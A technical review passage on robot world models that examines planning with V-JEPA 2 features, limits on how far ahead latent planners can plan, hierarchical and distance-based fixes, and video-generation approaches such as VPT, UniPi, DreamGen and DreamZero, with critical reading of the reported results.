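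Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, NVIDIA's seven-billion-parameter video generator, which was pretrained on 20 million hours of video. They trained Cosmos on DROID to take actions as input, then planned with it in the same way in the second laboratory. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC in that laboratory, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place.

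On the same graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Planning an 18-move pick-and-place therefore takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Because Cosmos was so slow, it tested only 80 possible moves per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC, so each possible move took about 150 times as long to test.

This is good evidence that predicting features takes less compute, but weaker evidence that it gives better predictions. With a tenth of the samples, the search using Cosmos might have missed good moves that the model would have scored well. Cosmos also generates video in a compressed form, which a second network expands into images, rather than working on raw pixels. As far as Assran and colleagues know, nobody had used a Cosmos model to control a robot before, so there was no established way to tune it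 for that.

### What was new to the robot?

Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* claims zero-shot planning with "unfamiliar objects in new environments". The rooms and the particular cup and box were new, though the homes and offices in DROID very likely contain other cups and boxes. The type of arm wasn't new, and neither were the movements, which DROID's operators make all the time. The result therefore shows transfer to a new place, but not to a new kind of skill. Earlier world models for robots had rarely worked in a new place without data from it.

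People also helped the robot in ways that the term "zero-shot" doesn't cover. They tried several camera positions by hand, kept one that worked in all the experiments, and chose the number of moves for each subgoal. Most importantly, they provided the subgoal images, which divide the task into stages and show a successful grasp before the robot has made one. Outside a laboratory, someone would have to produce such images for every task.

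*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* measures how much the subgoals matter. Its researchers, some of them at Meta, gave V-JEPA 2-AC only the final image for pick-and-place, and the model failed all 100 trials, 50 with a cup and 50 with a box. It succeeded in 30% of the trials that involved opening and closing drawers, where a straight push or pull was enough. The original success rates of 80% and 65% therefore measure how well the model follows a plan that a person has already made.

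### Did the video pretraining matter?

The original experiments don't isolate the effect of pretraining on robot control. That would require keeping the predictor, the robot data and the planner the same and changing only the encoder, for example to one trained on photographs or on much less video. Assran and colleagues made comparisons like this for other abilities. On a benchmark that requires recognising movements, V-JEPA 2 scored 75.3%, against 50.7% for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images. For robot control, however, they compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo and Cosmos, which differ from it in almost every respect.

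In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) partly tested whether a planner needs an encoder trained on video. They trained the same type of predictor on five frozen encoders and planned with three of them on simulated manipulation tasks. DINOv2 did best when the goal was far away. V-JEPA 2.1, Meta's updated encoder, did best with nearby subgoals and was the most consistent across all their tests. These results make it doubtful that a planner needs a video-trained encoder, at least in simulation, but the encoders also differ in their training data and in the form of their features.

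### What V-JEPA 2.1 changed

V-JEPA 2's encoder was good at recognising what happened in a clip but poor at fine spatial detail, such as where an object ends or how far away it is. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) traces this weakness to the original loss, which applies only to hidden patches. Nothing forces the features of a visible patch to describe that patch, so the network can use them to store information about the whole scene.

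V-JEPA 2.1 also applies the loss to visible patches, with more weight on those close to a hidden region. This raised the score on a test of labelling each pixel by object type from 22.2 to 33.8 out of 100, but accuracy at recognising actions fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss to several intermediate layers of the encoder, as well as the last, brought that accuracy back to 72.1%. Mur-Labadia and colleagues also replaced the one million still images with 142 million, took a much larger share of the training samples from YouTube and doubled the encoder to two billion parameters. The complete model's error in estimating depth was less than half that of V-JEPA 2.

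For the robot test, they trained a predictor of the same design on DROID and repeated the tasks with the cup, ten per skill:

| Encoder | Moves planned ahead | Time per action | Reach | Grasp | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 | 3 seconds | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1 | 3 seconds | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 8 | 14 seconds | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Mur-Labadia and colleagues used a different graphics card from the one in the 2025 experiments, so their 3 seconds and the earlier 16 seconds aren't directly comparable. They report a 20% improvement in grasping, which means eight successes in ten instead of six. One of the two extra successes came with the new encoder and the other with the longer planning horizon, but differences this small could easily be chance. Planning eight moves ahead made V-JEPA 2 worse but seems to have helped V-JEPA 2.1.

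The remaining failures were mostly errors in controlling the gripper rather than in judging distance. Sometimes the gripper closed too early to catch the cup, and sometimes it opened slightly on the way and dropped it. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, report the same kind of error in smaller models. They trained predictors of up to eight billion parameters on V-JEPA 2.1 features, after finding that performance didn't improve predictably with size on V-JEPA 2 features. Only predictors with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp. Their largest models can plan a pick-and-place on a real Franka arm from a single goal image, but they learned from 6,692 hours of action data, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used.

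## How far ahead can these models plan?

V-JEPA 2-AC could complete a pick-and-place task only when people supplied images of the intermediate stages. Researchers have since measured how far ahead such models can plan, but they disagree about whether the limit comes from the models' predictions or from how planners score them.

### Three obstacles

A world model's errors compound when it predicts several steps ahead, because it takes its own predictions as input and so starts each new step from a slightly wrong state. If every step adds an error of 1 millimetre to the gripper's position and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the prediction is 6 millimetres off after five steps and 16 centimetres off after 30. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* shows the effect on DROID recordings. Predicting two seconds ahead took up to 16 small steps. A second model that covered the whole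 interval in one step was less accurate up to one second ahead, but more accurate from about 1.5 seconds onwards.

The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible moves at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five moves and 10³⁰ sequences of 30. A planner that samples a few hundred sequences and refines the best ones is unlikely to start near a good one when the sequences are long.

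Finally, closeness to the goal image is a poor measure of progress when a task needs a detour, such as when the gripper has to move away from the goal position to fetch a cup. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) tested this on expert solutions to four simulated tasks. On a scale where 1 means the distance to the goal falls steadily, the expert paths scored only 0.48 to 0.75.

### The plannable range

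Alrasheed and colleagues compared five frozen encoders (V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2) and also measured how far ahead a world model gives useful guidance. They trained the predictors on recordings from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects.

Their test starts at some moment in an expert demonstration. The predictor receives the expert's next few actions and, separately, 100 random alternatives. Each action sequence gets a score for how close its predicted states come to the frame L steps later in the demonstration:

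score(actions) = min over k = 1, …, K of [1 − cos(predicted features after k steps, features of the frame L steps ahead)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction, so a low score means a close match. K is the number of steps the model predicts, normally five. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's. Guessing would put that average at 50%.

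With five-step predictions, the range was ten control steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and five for the other encoders. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks, typically about 33. For V-JEPA 2.1, the share of random action sequences that scored better than the expert's was under 1% with a target five steps away, 5% at ten steps and 33% at twenty. These averages come from only four tasks, all involving doors or drawers. For closing a drawer, the share reached 75% at twenty steps. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, but thresholds of 5% and 20% also gave ranges of 20 steps or less.

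Alrasheed and colleagues repeated the test on 2,958 recordings of a real WidowX arm from BridgeData V2, a public dataset. There the range was zero to five frames, at most one second. Meta's released V-JEPA 2-AC ranked the recorded actions well one frame ahead but at close to chance ten frames ahead, though it had been trained on a different arm.

The range was still ten steps for the largest predictor, which had 81 times as many parameters as the smallest and predicted more accurately. Training the predictor on chains of its own predictions helped only up to five steps. Predicting all the way to the target did help. With 20-step predictions and a target 20 steps away, the expert's actions always ranked above all 100 random alternatives. The errors had built up, but not enough to change this ranking. Slightly altered copies of the expert's actions were harder to tell from the originals, and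 2% to 25% of them ranked higher, depending on the size of the alterations.

### The same test with a perfect simulator

To separate the effect of the predictions from that of the scoring, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator. For each candidate action sequence, the software saved the state of the scene, carried out the actions, recorded the result and restored the scene. This gave the planner exact predictions for the next five steps. The planner scored each result by the true distance of the gripper and objects from a target on the expert's path.

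| Target | Success with perfect simulator | Success with learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ahead | 92% | 76% |
| 20 steps ahead | 41% | 40% |

Replacing the learned model with perfect prediction helps the planner reach a nearby target but makes almost no difference for a distant one. Five steps into a twenty-step task, a good start and a poor one can be equally far from the target, so predicting both exactly doesn't help the planner choose between them. The comparison is not quite exact, because the learned model measures distance in features rather than true positions.

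Prediction errors start to matter again once the rollout is long enough to reach the target. On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps away, extending the rollout from five steps to 20 raised success from 4% to 55% with the simulator, but only from 17% to 37% with the learned model.

### Replanning, longer rollouts and subgoals

Alrasheed and colleagues then tested the V-JEPA 2.1 planner on 16 whole tasks, 20 times each. In the "pure imagination" setting, the planner received only the first frame and then planned from its own predictions. In the replanning setting, it received a new image after every step.

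| Method | Steps predicted | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imagination | 5 | 23% |
| Pure imagination, six times the compute | 30 | 36% |
| Replanning | 5 | 30% |
| Replanning, same compute | 30 | 47% |
| Replanning, six times the compute | 30 | 52% |
| Replanning with expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | 5 | 76% |

New images probably help so little with a five-step rollout because they show where the robot is now but don't bring the goal within the rollout's range. The 47% result comes from testing 17 candidate sequences per round instead of 100 and predicting each one six times as far ahead.

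The goal image in these tests showed the end of the same episode, with every object in the right place. When the image came from another run, where the objects could be elsewhere, the success rate was 25% with five-step rollouts and 32% with 30-step rollouts, which used six times the compute. The subgoals help even more because they come from an expert's solution to the same episode, but the planner also needs a trained predictor. In a smaller comparison, planners given the same subgoals succeeded in 76% of episodes with a trained predictor and 0.8% with an untrained one. On tasks with new objects or movements, even the trained planner with subgoals succeeded in only 10% of episodes.

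### The TwoRoom study

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) traces a similar failure to the planner's measure of distance. In TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot has to travel between two rooms through a door, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The world model, a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 18 million parameters, learned from recordings of the task itself, so the study concerns planning and not the value of internet video.

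The predictions were still good 75 steps ahead, the furthest Singh could measure, with only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner predicted just 25 steps ahead, then compared the predicted features with those of the goal, and this comparison failed over long distances. The average distance between features was 15.9 for points less than 20 units apart and 20.7 for points 100 to 120 units apart, but it fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Far from the goal, moving further away could therefore look like progress. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot finished further from the goal than it had started.

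The features still contained the dot's position, which a simple linear formula recovered to within about 1.7 units. Singh kept the world model unchanged and made the planner compare these recovered positions instead, which raised success at 100 steps to 88%. A small network that learned to estimate how many steps separate two frames raised it to 98%. The network estimated 24% more steps between points on opposite sides of the wall than between equally distant points in the same room, a difference that straight-line distance can't capture.

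The step-counting network did worse on the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers. With those weights, planning reached 14% of goals using the original cost, 34% using the step-counting network and 70% using the recovered positions. Singh attributes this to a less accurate predictor, whose predicted features differed more from those of real frames. The small network handled these unfamiliar inputs badly, and adding predicted features to the network's training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

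### Other ways to measure progress

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training an extra network. The method links the features of each stored training frame to those of its nearest neighbours, then measures the distance to the goal along these links, much as a driver measures distance by road. In TwoRoom, this raised success at 75 steps from 27% to 95%.

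The comparison was also repeated with exact predictions from the simulator, on a smaller set of goals. At 75 steps, planning with the ordinary distance reached 19% of the goals, while planning with the shortest-path distance reached all of them. This is strong evidence that the predictor was not to blame in this task. The results are more mixed when a robot has to handle objects. In a task where a simulated arm moves a cube, exact predictions raised the shortest-path planner's success at 100 steps from 50% to 74%, so prediction errors caused some of the failures. The remaining failures may involve contact, because a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it but can't lift the cube. All the starting points and goals came from training episodes, so the tests don't show whether the method works in unfamiliar places.

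*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way to score candidate actions on a real arm. Its predictor learns to remove noise from the features of a future frame, given the actions that lead to it. The planner adds noise to the goal's features and measures how well the predictor restores them given the candidate actions. A small error means the goal is a likely result of those actions. The method used V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder and was trained on DROID and 200 recordings from the arm itself. It completed 85 of 100 trials, while a comparable predictor with the ordinary distance completed 60.

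In simulation, this cost function worked for more distant goals when the predictor was trained on longer intervals. With training intervals of up to half a second, it ranked actions no better than chance for goals two seconds away. With intervals of up to two seconds, it ranked the correct action in the top 2%. The ordinary distance improved almost as much with the longer training intervals, so the extra range came mainly from predicting further ahead rather than from the new cost function.

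### Planning in larger steps

Hierarchical planning produces the subgoals automatically. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* adds a second predictor to the V-JEPA 2-AC design to cover longer periods. A network compresses each stretch of movement into four numbers, called a macro-action, which keeps the high-level search small. The high-level planner searches for macro-actions whose predicted result matches the goal image. The first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the ordinary planner, and both planners replan after each move.

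On a real Franka arm given a single goal image, planning with coarse subgoals raised pick-and-place success from 0% to 70% with a cup and to 60% with a box. Success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. The models trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, which suggests that the subgoals lose some of the detail needed for grasping.

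Zhang and colleagues go further and give each level its own features. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, nearly twice that of a hierarchy whose levels share one set of features. The higher levels discarded the positions of the legs, which change quickly, and kept the robot's location. On DROID, they only compared the planned paths with those of human operators and did not control a robot.

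A single predictor can also make longer jumps. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a version of LeWorldModel to predict one to five steps ahead directly. Success in TwoRoom at 100 steps rose from 36% to 68%. They attribute the gain to errors building up less, but that is hard to reconcile with Singh's measurements and the perfect-prediction test by You and colleagues. Training on longer jumps may also have changed the encoder and made distances between features more informative, which could explain the gain.

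The following table compares three of these remedies on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position:

| Remedy | Goals 50 steps away | Farthest goals tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path distance (You and colleagues) | 43% → 63% | 13% → 28% (100 steps) |
| Variable-length prediction (Du and colleagues) | 46% → 60% | 8% → 12% (100 steps) |
| Hierarchical planning (*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*) | 55% → 78% | 17% → 61% (75 steps) |

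Of the three, hierarchical planning has the largest gains, but the studies used different world models and time limits. Du and colleagues allowed only 50 moves even for goals 100 steps away, which makes their task harder. However, they report the best of several planner variants for each distance, which makes their method look better.

### Choosing among a VLA's proposals

A long search also tends to find actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in AntMaze by carrying out planned actions from saved simulator states. During the first ten rounds of adjustment, both the predicted and the actual distance to the subgoal fell. Over the next 80 rounds, the predicted distance kept falling while the actual one hardly changed. When the world model chose among eight plans from such searches, it picked the best one 12%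 of the time, no better than chance. When it chose among eight plans from a separate network trained on recordings, it picked the best one 22% of the time.

This suggests using the world model to choose between plans instead of searching for them. Liu and colleagues let the separate network propose plans, made a few small corrections to them, and had the world model select one. Success rose from 68% to 89% with 1/26 of the planning compute.

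A VLA can also propose the actions. Alrasheed and colleagues had a fine-tuned π0 propose eight action sequences at each step. The V-JEPA 2.1 world model scored them, and the robot carried out the start of the best-scoring one. Across the 16 simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 65% to 77%, and it didn't fall on any task. On the seven tasks where π0 had the most room to improve, scoring with the world model produced 82% of the gain from scoring with a perfect simulator.

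The world model again received expert subgoals five steps ahead, and π0 did not, so the 12-point gain is not evidence of how well the combination would do without a demonstration. The learned predictions did contribute, since selection with an untrained predictor and the same subgoals did worse than π0 alone. Selection raised success from 25% to 49% on close variants of the training tasks. On tasks with new objects or movements, success rose only from 2.5% to 6%, because choosing among eight proposals can't help much when all of them are poor.

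## How are actions obtained from a model that generates video?

Given a photograph of a kitchen and the instruction "put the cup in the sink", a video generator can produce a clip of a robot doing this. If the clip is accurate, it contains a plan, so the robot doesn't have to search through thousands of possible moves as V-JEPA 2-AC does. But the clip contains no commands, so an inverse dynamics model has to infer them.

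### History: labelling web video with VPT

*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), is the best-known early success with this idea. The team trained a network to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. The web has hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft footage, but it doesn't show which keys the players pressed. The team therefore paid people to play while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

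This model, the labeller, has an easier task than a network that predicts the next keypress from past frames, which must infer what the player intends. The labeller also receives later frames, so if the view jumps upwards, the player must have pressed the jump key, whatever the reason. The labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as a network trained to imitate the same players directly. It identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly in recordings set aside for testing. Its accuracy on the web videos can't be checked in the same way because there is no log of those players' keypresses.

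Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of video online. They filtered out unsuitable segments, such as those with the player's face in a corner of the screen, and kept about 70,000 hours. The labeller assigned an action to every frame. A second network, the policy π, then learned to predict these labels from past frames alone, by minimising

loss = −Σ log π(labelled action at time t | frames 1 to t), summed over all t.

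In an hour of play, this policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches players need to make most tools, while the paid players made 5.44. The most successful version trained further on videos of the opening minutes of games, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. A network that practised without video pretraining earned almost no reward. Even with pretraining, the result took about 1.3 million practice games, far more attempts than a physical robot could make.

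The method needs surprisingly little logged play. With less than 10 hours, the resulting policies crafted nothing, and beyond about 100 hours they hardly improved. Baker and colleagues estimate that the necessary recordings cost about $2,000.

In Minecraft, the agent uses the same keyboard, mouse and screen as the people in the videos, so every frame has a correct action label. But a frame of a human hand on a cup has no correct robot command, because the hand isn't a gripper. Later methods avoid this problem by generating videos of the robot itself.

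### History: video as a plan in UniPi

UniPi, the system Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, uses two networks. A video generator receives an image of the current scene and an instruction, and produces a short video of the robot carrying it out. A small inverse dynamics model then converts the frames into commands. Only the inverse dynamics model needs action data. It can learn from a few recordings, even clumsy ones, because a failed grasp shows how commands move the arm just as well as a successful one.

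UniPi generates video with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. The video has to begin in the actual scene. In a simulated block-placing task, giving the model the current image during training raised success from 13% to 52%. Success rose to 59% when the model also received that image again for every frame and drafted a few widely spaced frames before filling in the rest.

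On instructions absent from training, UniPi succeeded in 60% of placing tasks and 46% of tasks such as putting a red block to the right of a cyan one. The best of four methods that predicted actions without generating video reached 13% and 10%. UniPi's generator was trained on 200,000 videos of a scripted robot in the same simulated world, so these results measure how well it handles new instructions and don't show that a small amount of robot data is enough.

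Du and colleagues also pretrained a generator on 14 million captioned videos and many more images, then fine-tuned it on about 5,800 videos of a real robot arm. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task was complete. It accepted 77.1% of the videos, compared with 72.6% without the pretraining. No real robot carried out these plans, so the test shows only that the videos usually ended with the task apparently complete.

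UniPi also executed each plan without observing the scene again. A realistic video could take a minute to generate, too long to make a new one after every movement. If the cup slipped from the gripper, the arm would still continue the planned motion.

### Generated video as training data: DreamGen

A slow generator is less of a problem if it finishes its work before the robot starts. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used one to produce training data, in four steps:

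1. They fine-tuned a pretrained video generator on teleoperated recordings of the target robot, so that it learned what the robot looks like and how its arms can move.
2. They gave the generator photographs of scenes and written instructions, and it produced videos of the robot following them.
3. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the same recordings, inferred the actions in these videos. (A latent action model can do this too.)
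4. They trained an ordinary robot policy on the videos and the inferred actions. Only this policy runs on the robot.

The main test used the GR1, a humanoid robot, and 2,884 recordings of it picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. The video generator then produced 50 videos for each of 14 tasks involving other actions, such as pouring water, ironing a shirt and opening a laptop. A policy trained only on these videos scored 43.2%, while the same policy trained on the real pick-and-place recordings scored 11.2%. On 13 tasks in places absent from the recordings, the scores were 28.5% and 0%, respectively.

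Some of the success rates that Jang and colleagues report here include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in the pouring task. Results ranged from 95% for watering flowers to 10% for closing a lunchbox. The new places were absent from the robot recordings but not from the generated videos, which started from photographs the researchers had taken there.

The experiment still shows how the two sources of data can complement each other. The robot recordings contain no pouring, so the generator must have learned to depict it mostly from its pretraining videos. The inverse dynamics model was trained without any examples of pouring, but it only has to infer how the arm moved between two frames. This should work as long as the new task consists of arm movements similar to those in the recordings.

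Generated data also helped with tasks that had real demonstrations. Most of these tasks had only 10 to 13 demonstrations, and adding generated videos raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on the GR1, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm and from 21% to 45.5% on the SO-100, a low-cost arm. The tasks included folding towels and scooping sweets, which are hard to simulate.

The method takes a lot of computing. For one simulated benchmark, Jang and colleagues generated 240,000 samples in 54 hours on 1,500 graphics cards, or about 20 minutes of one card's time per sample. The results also depend on the quality of the generated videos. If an object floats into the gripper in a clip, the inverse dynamics model will still output actions, and the policy will learn them. In simulation, policies performed better when the videos came from generators that scored higher on following instructions and obeying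 physics.

### One network for video and actions

Jang and Ye went on to lead the work on DreamZero, the world action model that NVIDIA published in February 2026. Instead of generating videos in advance, it generates them while the robot works, along with the actions. Ye and colleagues start from this factorisation:

p(video, actions | past, instruction, joints) = p(video | past, instruction, joints) × p(actions | past, video, joints)

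Here "past" means the frames so far, "joints" means the robot's current joint positions, and "video" and "actions" mean the frames and actions over the next few moments. The first factor is a video predictor and the second is an inverse dynamics model, the same pair as in UniPi.

The instruction appears only in the first factor. This assumes that, given the future video, the instruction adds no information about the actions. That is reasonable for most movements, but less so when different actions look the same on camera, such as gripping a cup lightly or firmly.

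UniPi trains separate networks for video and actions, while DreamZero trains one network to produce both. Ye and colleagues expect the single network to keep the actions more closely aligned with the video, though their ablation experiments don't compare the two designs. DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, an open video generator with 14 billion parameters pretrained on web video. It adds only small networks that read the joint positions and convert actions to and from the generator's internal format. The model then has to learn from robot recordings what this robot looks like when it moves and which commands go with which movements.

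### Joint flow matching

DreamZero learns by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to turn noise into data by moving along straight lines. The training software takes a stretch of a robot recording and compresses its frames into a list of numbers, z₁. The matching actions form a second list, a₁. It then draws two lists of random noise, z₀ and a₀, chooses a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

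z_t = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀  and  a_t = t·a₁ + (1 − t)·a₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real recording. The network u sees the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the data, v = [z₁, a₁] − [z₀, a₀]. Training minimises the squared error:

loss = average of w(t) · ‖ u([z_t, a_t]; earlier frames and actions, instruction, joints, t) − v ‖²

The weight w(t) determines how much each noise level counts.

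For example, suppose the true action is a single number, a movement of 6 centimetres, and the noise value is 2. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3, and the correct direction is 6 − 2 = 4. Moving from 3 in this direction for the remaining 0.75 gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, the true action.

When the robot is working, the true action is unknown, so the software starts from noise and follows the network's predicted directions in small steps. One step isn't enough for a good result because the noise could at first lead to many different futures (the gripper may pass the cup on the left or the right), and the network's best prediction points towards their average. Each step narrows the possibilities, so the next prediction is more definite.

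Video and actions go through this process together, with the same t, and at every step the partly formed video and actions influence each other. This is what "joint" training means, and it is the main difference from a pipeline that finishes the video before producing actions.

### Chunks and real frames

DreamZero generates video and actions in chunks of 1.6 seconds. On the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, each chunk contains eight video frames and 48 actions. The network uses up to 6.6 seconds of earlier video as context when it generates a chunk.

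A model that only generates video has to build each chunk on the previous one, including its mistakes. After the robot acts, DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in the network's memory with real frames from the robot's cameras. Errors in the predicted frames therefore can't build up from chunk to chunk, as they do in a planner's long rollouts. Replacing the frames doesn't undo a physical mistake, such as knocking over a cup, but the next prediction starts from the cup's actual position.

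DreamZero also skips the search that a JEPA planner needs. The network generates one future, and the robot acts on it without comparing alternatives. This saves time, but it makes DreamZero a form of imitation, with the limits that Yu describes.

### Tests on new places and new tasks

Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings with the AgiBot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. To keep the data varied, they dropped each task after 50 recordings, and the operators had to think of new ones. An average recording lasts 4.4 minutes and contains about 42 small steps.

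The comparison models were two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, trained on the same recordings. Each had two versions, one already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots and one with no earlier robot training. All tests used new locations and new objects. Each model made 80 attempts per test, eight at each of ten tasks, spread over four robots. The scores measure task progress.

| Tasks | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
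|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | near zero |
| Not in the training data | 39.5% | 16.3% | under 1% |

The tasks missing from the training data included ironing, untying shoelaces and painting with a brush. DreamZero did best at taking a hat off a mannequin (85.7%) and scored 59.2% at shaking hands. The VLAs in the middle column had seen much more robot data than DreamZero, so its lead can't come from having more action data. However, it has several times as many parameters as π0.5.

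An average progress of 39.5% means the robot finished at most 39.5% of its attempts, and probably far fewer, as in the DROID test described earlier (49% progress, 22.5% finished). These results are encouraging for research on new tasks but far from good enough for a robot in a home kitchen.

DreamZero's advantage was smaller after training on a specific job. Ye and colleagues recorded 33 hours of shirt folding, 12 hours of packing fruit and 40 hours of clearing tables, and fine-tuned all the models on each. DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit and about as good as the best VLA on the other two, with ten attempts per task. With dozens of hours of demonstrations for one job, how a model was pretrained may matter less.

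### Varied data and a larger generator

Shorter training runs, tested on easy pick-and-place tasks, give some idea of where the performance comes from:

| Model | Robot data (500 hours) | Task progress (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, 14 billion parameters | varied | 50% ± 6.3 |
| DreamZero, 14 billion parameters | repetitive, 70 tasks | 33% ± 4.2 |
| DreamZero, 5 billion parameters | varied | 21% ± 4.2 |
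| VLAs of either size | varied | 0% |

Ye and colleagues attribute the benefit of varied data to inverse dynamics, the part of the task that involves learning which command goes with which movement. To learn this, the network has to see commands in many different situations, and 500 hours of similar demonstrations cover few of them.

The gap between the two model sizes is 29 points, nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller generator more often produced videos with visual errors, and the robot then made the wrong movements. Two sizes are too few to predict how an even larger generator would perform, and Ye and colleagues don't try to. Robots controlled by VLAs often hovered near an object without touching it, even when the VLA was as large as DreamZero.

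### Twelve minutes of human video

Because one network learns both outputs, it can also train on video without actions, using only the video part of the loss. Ye and colleagues tested this on nine of the ten tasks missing from the AgiBot data. They filmed people doing each task eight times, for a total of 12 minutes, and separately filmed a different two-armed robot, the YAM, for 20 minutes. Then they continued DreamZero's training on an equal mix of the new video and the original recordings.

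| Added video | Task progress on the nine tasks (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% ± 7.6 |
| 12 minutes of people | 54.3% ± 10.4 |
| 20 minutes of the YAM robot | 55.4% ± 9.5 |

This is the most direct evidence from DreamZero that passive video can improve a robot's performance, but it is weak. The gain from human video is 16 points, with a standard error of √(7.6² + 10.4²) ≈ 12.9 points if the two scores are independent. The 95% interval is therefore about −9 to +41, so the true effect could be very large or zero. The interval for the YAM video is almost the same, at −7 to +41.

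These intervals may be too wide, since all three models attempted the same tasks and a task-by-task comparison could cancel out differences in difficulty. It is also mildly reassuring that both kinds of video gave a similar gain, although both gains are measured against the same baseline, and an unlucky baseline result would inflate both. The other two models also received 10,000 more training steps than the baseline. A control with the extra training but no new video would show how much those steps matter.

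The nine tasks are also not entirely new to the model, since it was trained on video of people performing them and only the robot's commands were missing. If a larger experiment confirms the effect, filming a task for just over a minute would still be a very easy way to teach it. The footage came from the researchers' own laboratory, so the result is weak evidence of how well ordinary internet video would work.

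### Thirty minutes with a new robot

Ye and colleagues also moved DreamZero to the YAM, this time to control it. They fine-tuned the AgiBot model on 55 recordings of the YAM, about 30 minutes of varied play covering 11 tasks. The robot then followed instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in these recordings, including a pumpkin, a teddy bear and a pot of instant noodles. They give examples but no success rate, so this result is hard to compare with their others.

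Before it was given the 30 minutes of data, the model had already trained on web video and 500 hours of recordings from the AgiBot. The two robots are also similar, since both have two arms with simple two-finger grippers. The experiment suggests that a model that already controls one robot can quickly learn the commands of a similar one. A team with a new robot and no such model couldn't expect half an hour of data to be enough. Ye and colleagues expect that robots with more joints, such as those with humanlike hands, would need more play data.

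### Where the failures begin

Ye and colleagues found that the robots' movements closely matched the generated videos, even when the robots failed. Most failures came from mistakes in the video. In one case, a robot was told to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard. The video showed it passing the marker from its left hand to its right, and the robot did the same and drew nothing. In another, a robot had to open an oven and put bread in it. The video showed it picking up the bread first, and the robot got stuck in front of the closed oven with the bread in its gripper.

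Ye and colleagues conclude that a better video generator would directly make a better robot policy. The comparison between the 5- and 14-billion-parameter models supports this. If they are right, progress in commercial video generation could improve robot policies without much more robot data.

However, the close match doesn't prove that the video causes the actions. The same network produces both at once, so a single misunderstanding of the instruction could make both wrong. Researchers could test this by replacing the generated video with a correct one and checking whether the actions improve. Ye and colleagues also don't report how many failures they examined, and in both cases they illustrate, the model chose the wrong thing to do rather than mispredicting how an object would move.

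### Speed and precision

The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds on one graphics card to generate 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have stood still most of the time. Ye and colleagues made it 38 times faster:

- The robot carries out one chunk while the network computes the next from the latest camera images.
- The network runs twice at each step, with and without the instruction, to strengthen the instruction's influence. Two cards now do this in parallel.
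- When successive predicted directions are nearly the same, the software reuses the old one. This reduces the number of full computations per chunk from 16 to 4.
- Compiled code and less precise arithmetic save further time.
- A variant called DreamZero-Flash needs only one step.

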